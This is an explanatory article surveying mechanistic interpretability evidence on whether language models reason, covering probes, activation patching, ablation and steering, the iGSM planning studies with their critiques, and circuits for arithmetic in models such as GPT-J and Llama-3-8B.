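# Evidence from inside language models that they reason: multi-step circuits, attention-head roles and the reasoning direction

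## What would show that a language model reasons?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, but nobody writes the procedure those weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that procedure. Researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, then alter some of them and observe how the output changes.

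Language models now solve hard research problems. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, as the journalist 张 reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). Researchers have not settled how such models arrive at their answers, in particular whether they work them out in steps or look them up. Anthropic's proof came from an internal research version of Claude, but most of the interpretability evidence on reasoning comes from open models with fewer than ten billion weights, and those findings may not apply to larger models.

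### Reasoning, recall and memorisation

A model can answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of Texas by using a single stored association. If the question is instead about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the answer is still "Austin", but anyone who has not seen this exact question before must first find Texas and then find its capital. Texas is the intermediate entity, the unstated item that links the two facts.

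But the model might answer the Dallas question without first working out that Dallas is in Texas. Dallas and Austin occur together in many texts, and training could leave a direct association between them. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this a factual shortcut in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning. The output is the same either way, so researchers can only tell the two cases apart by looking inside the model.

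Pan and colleagues define multi-step reasoning as drawing a conclusion through a sequence of intermediate steps, each building on the one before. The steps may appear as text that the model generates before its answer (written reasoning, or chain of thought) or stay inside the activations (latent reasoning). Recall is producing a fact that training stored in the weights. In memorisation, which is weaker than recall, the model answers from familiar training examples and fails when someone systematically varies the question. For example, a model that recalls the answer to the question about Texas gives "Austin" however the question is worded, whereas a model that has memorised it succeeds only with the wording of a particular quiz.

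How much reasoning a question requires depends on what the model has already seen. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to work out the fourth problem, while the second can perhaps complete problem 10,001 by following a familiar pattern. A model needs even less processing if the test question itself was in its training data. The answer is correct in each case, so a score on a reasoning benchmark is, on its own, weak evidence about the process that produced it.

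Nwadike and colleagues also propose a stricter criterion for reasoning than Pan and colleagues do. They treat reasoning as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on intermediate results. A single pass through a network with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for an unlimited number of steps, so they prefer to evaluate the written steps. This is a fair point about long problems, but the Dallas question needs only two steps. A model that computes "Texas" internally and then uses it has done something different from a lookup, even if it could not carry out twenty steps. Most experiments on latent reasoning use this weaker criterion, and their results support claims about short chains only.

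In this literature, "retrieval" can mean either recall from the model's weights or in-context retrieval, in which the model finds and copies information from the prompt or from text it has already generated. If a user writes that the capital of an invented country is Melk and later asks for that capital, the weights don't contain the answer, and the model only has to find the word and repeat it. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates knowledge recalling from the identification of material in the context, and treats latent reasoning as a further stage that combines the results of both. The components that researchers call retrieval heads do in-context retrieval, not recall from the weights.

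### What a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. The running total is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write it as follows (with a normalisation step left out):

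h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output(l) + MLP output(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream after layer l. Within each layer, the attention output is added to the stream first, and the MLP then takes the updated stream as input. Applying the equation repeatedly gives the final vector as the sum of the initial token vector and everything the layers have added. In experiments, researchers can therefore remove or replace one term of the sum and run the rest of the model.

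The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, the only components that move information between token positions. Each head computes a query vector from the current position, and a key and a value vector from that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. For two positions with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. These weights determine how much the head reads from each position. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The value vectors and output matrix determine what the head writes from the positions it reads.

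The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads usually route and combine information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often supply stored facts.

Such parts can form a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. For example, the natural continuation of the sequence A B C A B is C, and researchers found a circuit that produces it in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. A head in the first layer writes information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the last B, a head in the second layer has a query that matches this information, so it attends to C and copies it. This is only in-context retrieval,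 but it requires one component to use what another has computed, as latent reasoning also does.

The steps must also happen in the right order. A layer can use only the output of earlier layers, so if a model first identifies Texas in its last layer, no later layer can find the capital. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. Written reasoning loosens this limit because each generated token becomes input to another full pass.

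### Reading activations

The oldest of the common methods is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. To look for the intermediate entity, a researcher could record the residual stream on several thousand questions about cities and train a probe to predict each city's state. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activations contain enough information to identify the state.

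A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The probe may also be doing the work itself. In the Dallas case, the activations contain the name of the city, and a sufficiently flexible probe could learn which city belongs to which state. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple linear probes and a control in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 92 per cent on the real labels and 88 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of only 4 percentage points, so its high score is very little evidence about the model.

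The logit lens applies a transformer's output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, and needs no training. The model normally multiplies the last residual vector by this matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. If "Texas" ranked high halfway through the model and "Austin" only near the end, that would at least look like two steps. But middle layers may not encode information in the format the output matrix expects, so the lens can miss "Texas" even when the model represents it. Finding "Texas" also wouldn't show that later layers use it.

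Researchers have since built better lenses. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but because it learns by matching the model's final prediction, it tends to miss the intermediate results that matter most here. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, estimates how an activation influences later output by averaging the effect of small changes over many prompts. Barez and colleagues report that it works best in layers between roughly 38 and 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. It still reads one token at a time, which is awkward for concepts that take several tokens.

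### Changing activations

To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with the model's computation. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which has three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the altered run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, the model processes the altered prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

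The usual measure is the difference between two logits, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Say that this answer score is 4 on the clean run, −2 on the altered run and 1 after patching. Altering the prompt cost 6 points and the patch won back 3 of them:

(1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5

The patch restored half of the effect, on a scale where 0 means it changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. An activation late in the model already contains the results of earlier layers, so patching it also carries over their contribution. The component itself therefore need not account for half of the effect, and the values for different components need not add up to 1.

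Which components patching finds depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds the components that handle the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one finds those that handle the language. Patching misses components that respond identically to both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

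A researcher who patches in only one direction can miss components that matter. Inserting clean activations into an altered run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting altered activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with three components, where C gives the right output only if both A and B are correct. Restoring A alone doesn't repair the output, because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone is enough to spoil it. If C instead needs only one of A and B to be correct, restoring either one repairs the output and breaking just one has no effect.

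Results also vary with seemingly minor experimental choices. Zhang and Nanda repeated a well-known experiment on factual recall in OpenAI's open model GPT-2 XL. When they added random noise to the subject's name in the prompt, the effect of patching MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with another one instead, the peak largely disappeared. Across variants of the experiment, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use, and they recommend replacing the subject instead.

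Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher removes a component's output by setting it to zero or to its average value, then checks what the model fails to do. A drop in performance shows that something in that output mattered, but not which part, because the same head may help with grammar, the language of the sentence and the landmark. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other components sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation offsets about 70 per cent of the loss, so a head that contributes 3 points to the answer score would appear to contribute only 0.9.

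Researchers can also ablate a single direction in the residual stream. If a probe has found a direction that encodes the state, they subtract each activation's component along it and check whether the model's answers get worse. If so, the model was probably using that information, provided the subtraction did not damage something else. Unchanged answers may mean that the model holds a second copy elsewhere.

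Steering adds a vector v to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, with α setting the strength. A common way to find v is to average the activations on each of two sets of prompts and take the difference. The reasoning direction is found this way, by contrasting reasoning questions with recall questions. When steering reliably changes a behaviour, the direction has a causal influence on it. But the vector may alter several features at once, and it may produce the behaviour by a route that the model does not normally take. Patching carries a similar risk. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recounts research showing that patching a chosen part of an activation can move the output through a parallel pathway that is otherwise dormant.

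### Attribution graphs

Patching components one by one shows which ones matter but little about how they connect. An attribution graph maps those connections for a single prompt. In the version Barez and colleagues describe, researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs that expresses their computation through many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as a place or a part of speech. The researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to each later one and to the output. In the Dallas case, they would look for a path from Dallas features through Texas features to the token "Austin", and for a path that bypasses Texas.

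A graph can show both paths at once, which makes it a good source of hypotheses about shortcuts. But the replacement only approximates the MLPs, so the graph may miss part of the computation. The calculation also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph traces what the heads carried but not why they attended where they did. A raw graph is usually too large to understand until someone prunes it and groups its features. Because it covers only one prompt and one output token, researchers need further interventions to establish whether the path is real and whether it recurs on other prompts.

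### Grades of evidence

These methods support claims of different strength, and much confusion in the literature comes from using evidence for one claim to assert another. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels from the theory of causation: what occurs together, what happens when one intervenes, and what would have happened in the same case had something been different. Evidence at a lower level is not enough to support a claim at a higher one. A somewhat finer scale is useful for claims about reasoning.

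| What researchers have established | Typical test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| They can read the property out of the activations | Probe or logit lens | Whether the model uses it |
| The model uses the property | Patching or steering that changes the answer as expected | Which components compute it, and whether other routes exist |
| A component is necessary | Ablation, or patching altered activations into a clean run | What the component does, and what else the task requires |
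| A set of components suffices | A run with everything outside the set replaced | Which algorithm the set carries out |
| They know the algorithm, and it predicts new behaviour, including errors | Forecasts for questions that played no part in the analysis | How far the account extends beyond the cases tested |

Necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree, and Barez and colleagues give a formula for each. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and 20 per cent after a researcher ablates a set of heads, the necessity score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. If it answers 60 per cent correctly when only those heads work normally, the sufficiency score is 60/80, also 0.75. These scores mean little unless researchers compare them with scores for the same number of randomly chosen heads and check that the ablation leaves unrelated abilities intact. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit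 typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and the remainder may well include the difficult cases.

A high score is also easy to over-interpret, because several circuits, or several descriptions of one circuit, can be compatible with the same score. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a dedicated section on the assumptions under which its experiments would identify a cause. The papers tended to offer a good validation score instead. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the sample is not representative.

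The best available way to narrow these down is to test their predictions. If a model answers the Dallas question by finding the state and then the state's capital, replacing the activation that encodes the state with the corresponding one from a question about Savannah should change the answer to "Atlanta". The account should also predict mistakes: if the model internally assigns a border town to the wrong state, it should name that state's capital. If the model instead associated towns directly with capitals, there would be no particular reason to expect this mistake. Errors are especially informative because far fewer procedures lead to a particular wrong answer than to the right one.

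## Does a model work out the structure of a maths problem before it writes the solution?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on only artificial school maths problems, so they knew every step of the correct procedure and controlled everything the models saw in training. Predictions about a model's errors are easiest to test under these conditions. The researchers then used probes to find out what the models had worked out before writing the first line of a solution. It is an important early study of planning inside language models, although later work has weakened some of its conclusions.

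### Problems with a known structure

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school maths, has only about 7,500 training problems, and a model trained on internet text may already have seen them or close variants. Ye and colleagues therefore wrote iGSM, a generator that can produce unlimited new problems. Each problem describes quantities such as the number of film studios in a school or of daypacks in each film studio. The sentences come in random order, and each either gives a number or defines a quantity in terms of others. Some quantities never appear in the text. To find the total number of backpacks in a school, for example, the model has to combine the number of classrooms with the number of backpacks in each.

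Each problem has a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to the ones that depend on it. The generator uses this graph to write a solution with one sentence for each quantity the answer needs, placing each quantity after the ones it depends on. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap around after 22 and 17 + 13 gives 7. A small model can learn every such sum and product, so its errors should come from choosing the wrong step rather than from miscalculating.

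Difficulty depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations in the solution. In the easier version of iGSM, Ye and colleagues trained on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on problems with 20 to 23. In the harder version, they trained on up to 21 and tested on 28 to 32. They also made sure that no solution template, meaning a solution with its numbers and names removed, appeared in both training and testing. They estimate that there are at least 90 trillion templates with 21 operations, far too many for a model with about 124 million weights to store.

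The main model had the 12-layer architecture of GPT-2 small, with a newer way of encoding token positions. In a shorter conference version of the study, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that this model solved 99.1 per cent of problems with 15 operations, 91.8 per cent with 20 and 76.8 per cent with 23. The model trained on the harder version solved 82.8 per cent of problems with 32 operations. A program checked every step and marked a solution wrong if any step was wrong.

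The results on longer problems have been hard to reproduce. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, followed the recipe for the easier version and obtained 98.3 per cent at 15 operations, 77.0 per cent at 20 and 39.7 per cent at 23, by the same strict standard. Training for twice as long raised the figure at 23 operations to 41.3 per cent. The model generalises to longer problems than those it was trained on, but probably less well than Ye and colleagues reported.

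Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, finds even the original result unimpressive. The longer problems differ from the training problems only in the number of sentences, the sentences all have the same form, and many are nonsense as English. The billions of templates come from combining a handful of choices at each operation. Davis is right that the problems are far less varied than real ones, but storing templates can't explain success on templates the model has never seen. The model must have learned some procedure, even if it works only on problems of this kind.

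### Six questions about a small problem

Suppose a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution is X = 5, then Y = 7. A model could also calculate E = 8 and still get the right answer. On the easier version of iGSM, correct solutions included an average of 0.00 unneeded quantities, even at 23 operations.

To write such short solutions, a model must choose which quantities to calculate as well as calculate them. Once it has written X = 5, it could compute either E or Y, and only the question determines which one matters. Ye and colleagues broke this choice down into six properties that a probe could look for. The table gives the correct answer for each property in the small problem.

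| Property | Before the solution begins | After the model has written X = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary: the answer requires this quantity | X and Y, but not E | The same |
| Depends: one quantity depends on another, directly or through others | E on X, and Y on X | The same |
| Known: the solution has already reached this quantity | None | X |
| Value: the number found so far | None | 5 for X, none for E or Y |
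| Can come next: everything this quantity depends on is known | X | E and Y |
| Necessary and next: both conditions hold | X | Y |

They tested "depends" at the end of the problem description, before the model had seen the question, and "necessary" immediately after the question. They tested the other four before the solution began and after each sentence of the solution.

### How the probe works

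An ordinary probe chooses from a fixed list of labels, but here the quantities change from problem to problem, so Ye and colleagues had to tell the model which quantity they were asking about. To test whether a quantity E is necessary, they cut the text after the question and appended the name of E between a start marker and an end marker. They ran the model on this text with its weights frozen, took the last layer's activation at the end marker, and trained a linear classifier on it to answer yes or no.

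The model had never seen such markers, so the researchers also trained a small change to its input embedding, the table that converts each token into a vector. The change had rank 8, so it could shift those 768-dimensional vectors only within an eight-dimensional subspace. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a transformer with random weights. If the probe did much better on the trained model, its success had to depend on something the trained model had learned.

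It did much better, except on some of the hardest problems. The probe for "necessary" was right 99.8 per cent of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7 per cent on those with 23. With 23 operations, the probe for "can come next" was right 99.0 per cent of the time and the one for "necessary and next" 98.7 per cent. The last figure makes the probe look better than it is, because always answering no would score about 92 per cent. When the true answer was yes, that probe was right 93.4 per cent of the time.

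The probes also worked for quantities that play no part in the answer, with scores for "depends" and "can come next" that never fell below 97 per cent. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a skill beyond what its training data required, since the training solutions never compute anything unnecessary. Davis objects that the model learned to predict the next token, and that knowing the dependencies probably helps with that. This seems right, because when the question comes last, the activations at earlier positions cannot reflect it, so any dependencies the model works out there must include some that the answer doesn't need.

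The probe doesn't quite establish Ye and colleagues' further conclusion that the model has the full list of necessary quantities before it starts to write. The appended name passes through all twelve layers, whose attention heads have access to the whole problem, so the model may work out whether E is necessary only when the probe supplies its name. The random control can't exclude this, because a random network has no learned procedure for the name to trigger. The probe also had as many training steps as the model, 100,000, although each step used half as many examples.

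The model's short solutions are good evidence that it does some latent reasoning before it writes the first sentence. Davis argues that they imply a complete plan, but to write that sentence the model needs only one quantity that is necessary for the answer and ready to compute, not the full list of necessary quantities. Finding that one quantity may still require tracing a long chain back from the question.

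The probing experiments also did not test whether the model uses the information the probes found, because Ye and colleagues did not patch, ablate or steer any activations.

### Do short solutions require planning?

Puduppully and colleagues considered a simpler explanation for the short solutions, which is that long problems often contain little to leave out. At 20 operations, half of the problems state nothing that the answer doesn't need. They therefore generated problems that typically had between 6 and 11 unneeded sentences. The model still kept its solutions short, and at most 1.3 per cent of its solutions with correct answers included an unneeded quantity.

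The model did worse on another test. The generator builds a chain of quantities, and in training the question is always about the last one, so a model might learn to work towards the end of the chain whatever the question is. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked for a randomly chosen quantity. The share of correct answers that included unneeded quantities rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent on ordinary problems generated with 20 operations, and from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent on the problems with more unneeded sentences. Of the unneeded quantities the model included, 89 to 97 per cent lay on the way to the original end point, compared with 18 to 28 per cent of all the unneeded quantities available.

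They conclude that the standard test cannot distinguish planning from a habit of working towards the end of the chain. They are right about the test, but their own results show that the habit plays only a small part. A model that ignored the question would add unneeded steps to nearly every problem whose new question could be answered partway along the chain, but this model left them out of more than 90 per cent of its correct solutions. It seems to select steps according to the question, with some bias towards the questions it was trained on.

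Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on solutions that calculate every quantity in the problem, and its own solutions then included nearly all of them. The preference for short solutions therefore comes from the training data. But to follow that preference on a new problem, a model must still work out which quantities it can skip.

### Mistakes that the probes anticipate

If the probes pick up what guides the model's choices, they should be wrong about the same quantities as the model. Ye and colleagues tested this on problems with a changed question, where the model sometimes calculates things it doesn't need. For problems originally generated with 32 operations, they found 1,566 unneeded quantities in otherwise correct solutions. Before the model had written anything, the probe had classified 1,196 of these, or 76 per cent, as necessary. Across all quantities in such problems,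 it was wrong only 8 per cent of the time.

This is the study's best evidence that the probes detect something relevant to what the model writes. A probe that solved the problem independently would not be expected to make the same mistakes as the model. But some quantities may be hard for any method to classify, which would produce some overlap anyway. The figures also measure only how often the model's extra steps followed a wrong classification. Using the probe as a warning would require knowing how often a wrong classification leads to an extra step, which Ye and colleagues do not report.

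The probes were less successful at anticipating wrong answers. The model's first mistake is typically to start calculating a quantity before it has everything that quantity depends on. At 32 operations, the probe for "can come next" correctly classified 62.5 per cent of these first wrong quantities as not ready, but the model calculated them anyway. The probe for "necessary and next" was right about 47.2 per cent of them, compared with 98.3 per cent of all quantities. Ye and colleagues attribute the wrong answers mainly to internal misjudgements about which step can come next, but by these figures such misjudgements account for only around half of the wrong answers.

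In a companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest why the model might write a step that the probe can identify as wrong. They propose that there are many candidate quantities before the model writes a name. Once it has written one, its attention shifts to calculating that quantity, and missing information becomes easier to detect. If so, the probe has an advantage over the model, because it starts after the name has been written. That would support the suspicion that the probe measures what the model can work out once a quantity is named, rather than what it had worked out beforehand.

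The companion paper also tested whether the probe could help the model correct its mistakes. Whenever the probe detected a mistake, the researchers returned the model to the end of the previous sentence and let it try again, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy on problems with 23 operations only from about 78 to 80 per cent. The probe was right for about 99 per cent of all quantities but caught only around 60 per cent of first mistakes, which were the ones it needed to catch. Training a new model on solutions that contained wrong steps followed by corrections raised accuracy to about 95 per cent.

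Ye and colleagues saw both kinds of mistake, unneeded quantities and premature ones, in OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose activations they could not inspect. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) later found signs of errors inside a model trained on ordinary text, using probes trained on the activation at the equals sign in each written calculation. The best probes predicted with roughly 92 per cent accuracy the number the model was about to write, and others could recover the correct number. But the predicted number is the very next thing the model writes, so this result reveals little about planning.

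### Why depth matters

A model may need to trace many dependencies back from the question before it can write the first step of a long solution. If so, adding layers should help more than making each layer wider.

Ye and colleagues compared models of different depths and widths on problems with 32 operations. A model with 4 layers and vectors of 1,920 numbers solved 27.3 per cent. One with 16 layers and vectors of 640 numbers solved 88.5 per cent, despite having about half as many weights. The shallow model's score rose to 53.2 per cent when the question came before the problem. This makes sense if the difficulty is tracing dependencies, because putting the question first lets the model use it while processing each sentence.

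They also trained probes for "necessary" at every layer of a 20-layer model. Probes on early layers did well on quantities close to the question in the dependency graph, while probes on deeper layers were better at those further away, up to a distance of eight steps. This is what one would expect if the model traced the dependencies back gradually from layer to layer. But the probe results are only a correlation, and the comparison between model shapes does not show that the extra layers improve planning in particular.

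Ye and colleagues add that a single layer may carry out more than one step, and that a model could manage with fewer layers if it wrote out its search for the necessary quantities. Davis thinks these qualifications make the result uninteresting. They do mean that nobody can calculate how many layers a problem requires from the number of steps. But the smaller model's lead of 61 percentage points still needs an explanation, and the need for sequential steps is a plausible one.

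Puduppully and colleagues also trained a 12-layer model to give only the final answer, which gives a rough idea of how much such a model can do without writing out the steps. It was right on 98.2 per cent of problems with 5 operations, 58.2 per cent with 10 and 24.7 per cent with 15. Always answering zero would score about 15 per cent. The model can evidently combine several operations inside its activations, but its accuracy is close to guessing by 15 operations. A model that writes out its solution doesn't necessarily do the same calculations before it starts writing.

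### Planning in models trained on ordinary text

All these models were trained only on iGSM problems, and Davis denies that they are language models. Pretrained models, which learn from large collections of ordinary text, may not prepare their solutions in the same way. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) is the closest counterpart to the original test. It uses small probes to reconstruct the dependency graph of a reasoning problem from a pretrained model's activations. The probes estimate how deep each item lies in the graph, how far apart two items are and whether an arrow connects them. The study also examines whether the model uses this structure or merely contains it. However, it takes the activations that correspond to each item in the graph, so finding the structure there doesn't necessarily mean that the model had completed it before writing.

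Most other work on planning in pretrained models concerns tasks that are easier to control than mathematics. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model might settle on "rabbit" before it starts the second line and write towards it, or it might improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end. The model counts as planning only if a representation of the later word is active early and influences the words in between. The iGSM probes provide evidence of the early representation, but not of its influence.

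Research on couplets also suggests that a model's size affects whether it plans. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets to detect the coming rhyme. If a model plans the rhyme, the probe should do better at the line break than at later positions within the second line. The study found a clear difference only in the largest model of each family, and not in the Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights or the Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion. The iGSM model was far smaller than any of these, but it was trained on only one kind of problem, so its success doesn't imply that a general model of the same size would plan.

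How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text. They found that predictions draw mostly on recent computations, although earlier ones contribute too. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't write, much as the iGSM model's activations reflected dependencies that the answer didn't need.

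*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes to predict features of a whole response, such as which animal would appear in a story. Their accuracy was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The study interprets the early peak as a sign of planning. But a prompt may make one animal much more likely than the others, and a probe could detect this even if the model had not yet selected an animal.

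There is some evidence that pretrained models do the calculation only while writing the solution. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found that on multi-step arithmetic the models had not yet derived an answer by the end of the problem statement, and calculated the intermediate results while generating the written steps. This is compatible with the findings on iGSM, since a model can determine which quantities it will need before calculating any of them.

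## How do pretrained models carry out multi-step arithmetic?

A model that writes out every step of a solution still has to do each calculation internally. After "36 + 59 =", it has one pass through its layers to produce the next token, which should be 95. Such sums are convenient to study because each has one right answer, researchers can easily change the operands (the numbers to be combined), and many models encode each small number as a single token.

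### From the operands to the last token

An early study of this kind used activation patching to locate the components that matter. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They repeated the experiments on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic. They patched one component at a time from a first question into a second that differed only in its operands, and measured how far the probabilities shifted from the second question's answer, r′, to the first question's answer, r:

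indirect effect = ½ × [(P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′)]

Here P is a probability before patching and P\* is the same probability after. If the patch raises the probability of r from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of r′ from 0.6 to 0.3, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5.

In GPT-J, the effect was large for the first MLP at the operands, for attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and for MLPs at the last token around layer 20. This suggests that attention copies the operands to the end of the question, where later MLPs calculate the result.

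To check this, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching between these questions changes the operands but not the result, so it should still have an effect in components that carry the operands and almost none in components that carry only the result. The last-token MLPs in the second half of GPT-J accounted for 40.2 per cent of the effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic scale, when the answers differed, but only 4.4 per cent when the answers were the same. Their share also fell in the other three models, from between 33 and 44 per cent to between 5 and 8 per cent. The pattern for attention in GPT-J hardly changed.

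These MLPs also mattered much less on other tasks. Their share was 8.7 per cent when GPT-J had to repeat a number from the prompt and 4.2 per cent when it had to recall a fact. They therefore seem to do something specific to calculation, but the experiment shows only where the result appears, not how the MLPs obtain it.

### How little communication a sum needs

Because attention operates in every layer, a model could compute A + B + C by adding A and B at B's position, storing the sum there and later copying it to the last token's position. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed as much communication between positions as possible to test whether models need to do this.

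They did so in three stages. In the early layers, they replaced the activation at each position with its average over many problems that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. This preserves the number at that position and the general form of the problem, but removes information about the other operands. For the next few layers, they let the last token read from all positions, while every other position could read only from itself. In the remaining layers, the last token could also read only from itself, so the rest of the calculation had to happen there. All positions could still read the marker that begins the text, because the model stops working without it.

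Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, solved 99.4 per cent of problems of the form A + B + C. Mamidanna and colleagues then stopped its token positions from sharing information in the first 15 layers and allowed transfer only in the next two. The model still solved 99.5 per cent of the problems it had solved before. Its performance collapsed when transfer began one layer later or lasted only one layer. The two transfer layers have 64 attention heads, and accuracy stayed above 95 per cent with 59 of them removed. Three of the remaining five heads each attended mainly to a different operand.

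In the restricted model, the position of B never receives information about A, so it cannot hold A + B. The model's success is good evidence that Llama-3-8B doesn't have to calculate a partial sum at one position and pass it to another, though the full model might still do so redundantly. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the model adds two numbers at the last token in one layer and the third in a later one, since about 15 layers remain after the transfer. The logit lens finds the correct answer only from around layer 24.

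The result is less clear outside the Llama 3 models. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J needed seven and eight layers of transfer for problems with only two operands, and even then kept 44 to 79 per cent of their correct answers, depending on the operation. The restricted Llama-3-8B could also handle a sum phrased as "The sum of A and B is", but it solved at most 2 per cent of problems that posed the same calculation as a short story about cookies or a line of Python code. Presumably more information has to move between positions when the model must first work out what to add.

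### What the MLPs compute

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in the late MLPs, which are the numbers that an MLP computes between its two matrices. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B and reported similar results for Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5 per cent) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

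Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule of thumb. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 159. Other neurons respond when the first operand is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron adds a little to the logits of the numbers its rule allows, and the correct answer ends up with the highest logit because it fits many rules at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

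The researchers could match 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. Their criterion was fairly generous, because they chose the types after inspecting the neurons and required an overlap of only 60 per cent. The ablations are better evidence. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems its rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. The model kept most of its accuracy because several other rules still supported the right answer.

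The problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, although one might expect a model with only a patchwork of rules to fail where few of them apply. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong, so the rules seem to fail because they are imprecise.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly procedure. They first found that the residual stream at a number a is close to a linear combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair places the number on a circle. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 are at the same point. The circles and the straight line for a together form a generalised helix.

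To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they replaced the real activation with the nine-part helix approximation. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activation and 3.09 for an approximation with nine powers of a. The helix therefore carries most of the information the model needs for addition. It did worse on some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, where a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions was more effective.

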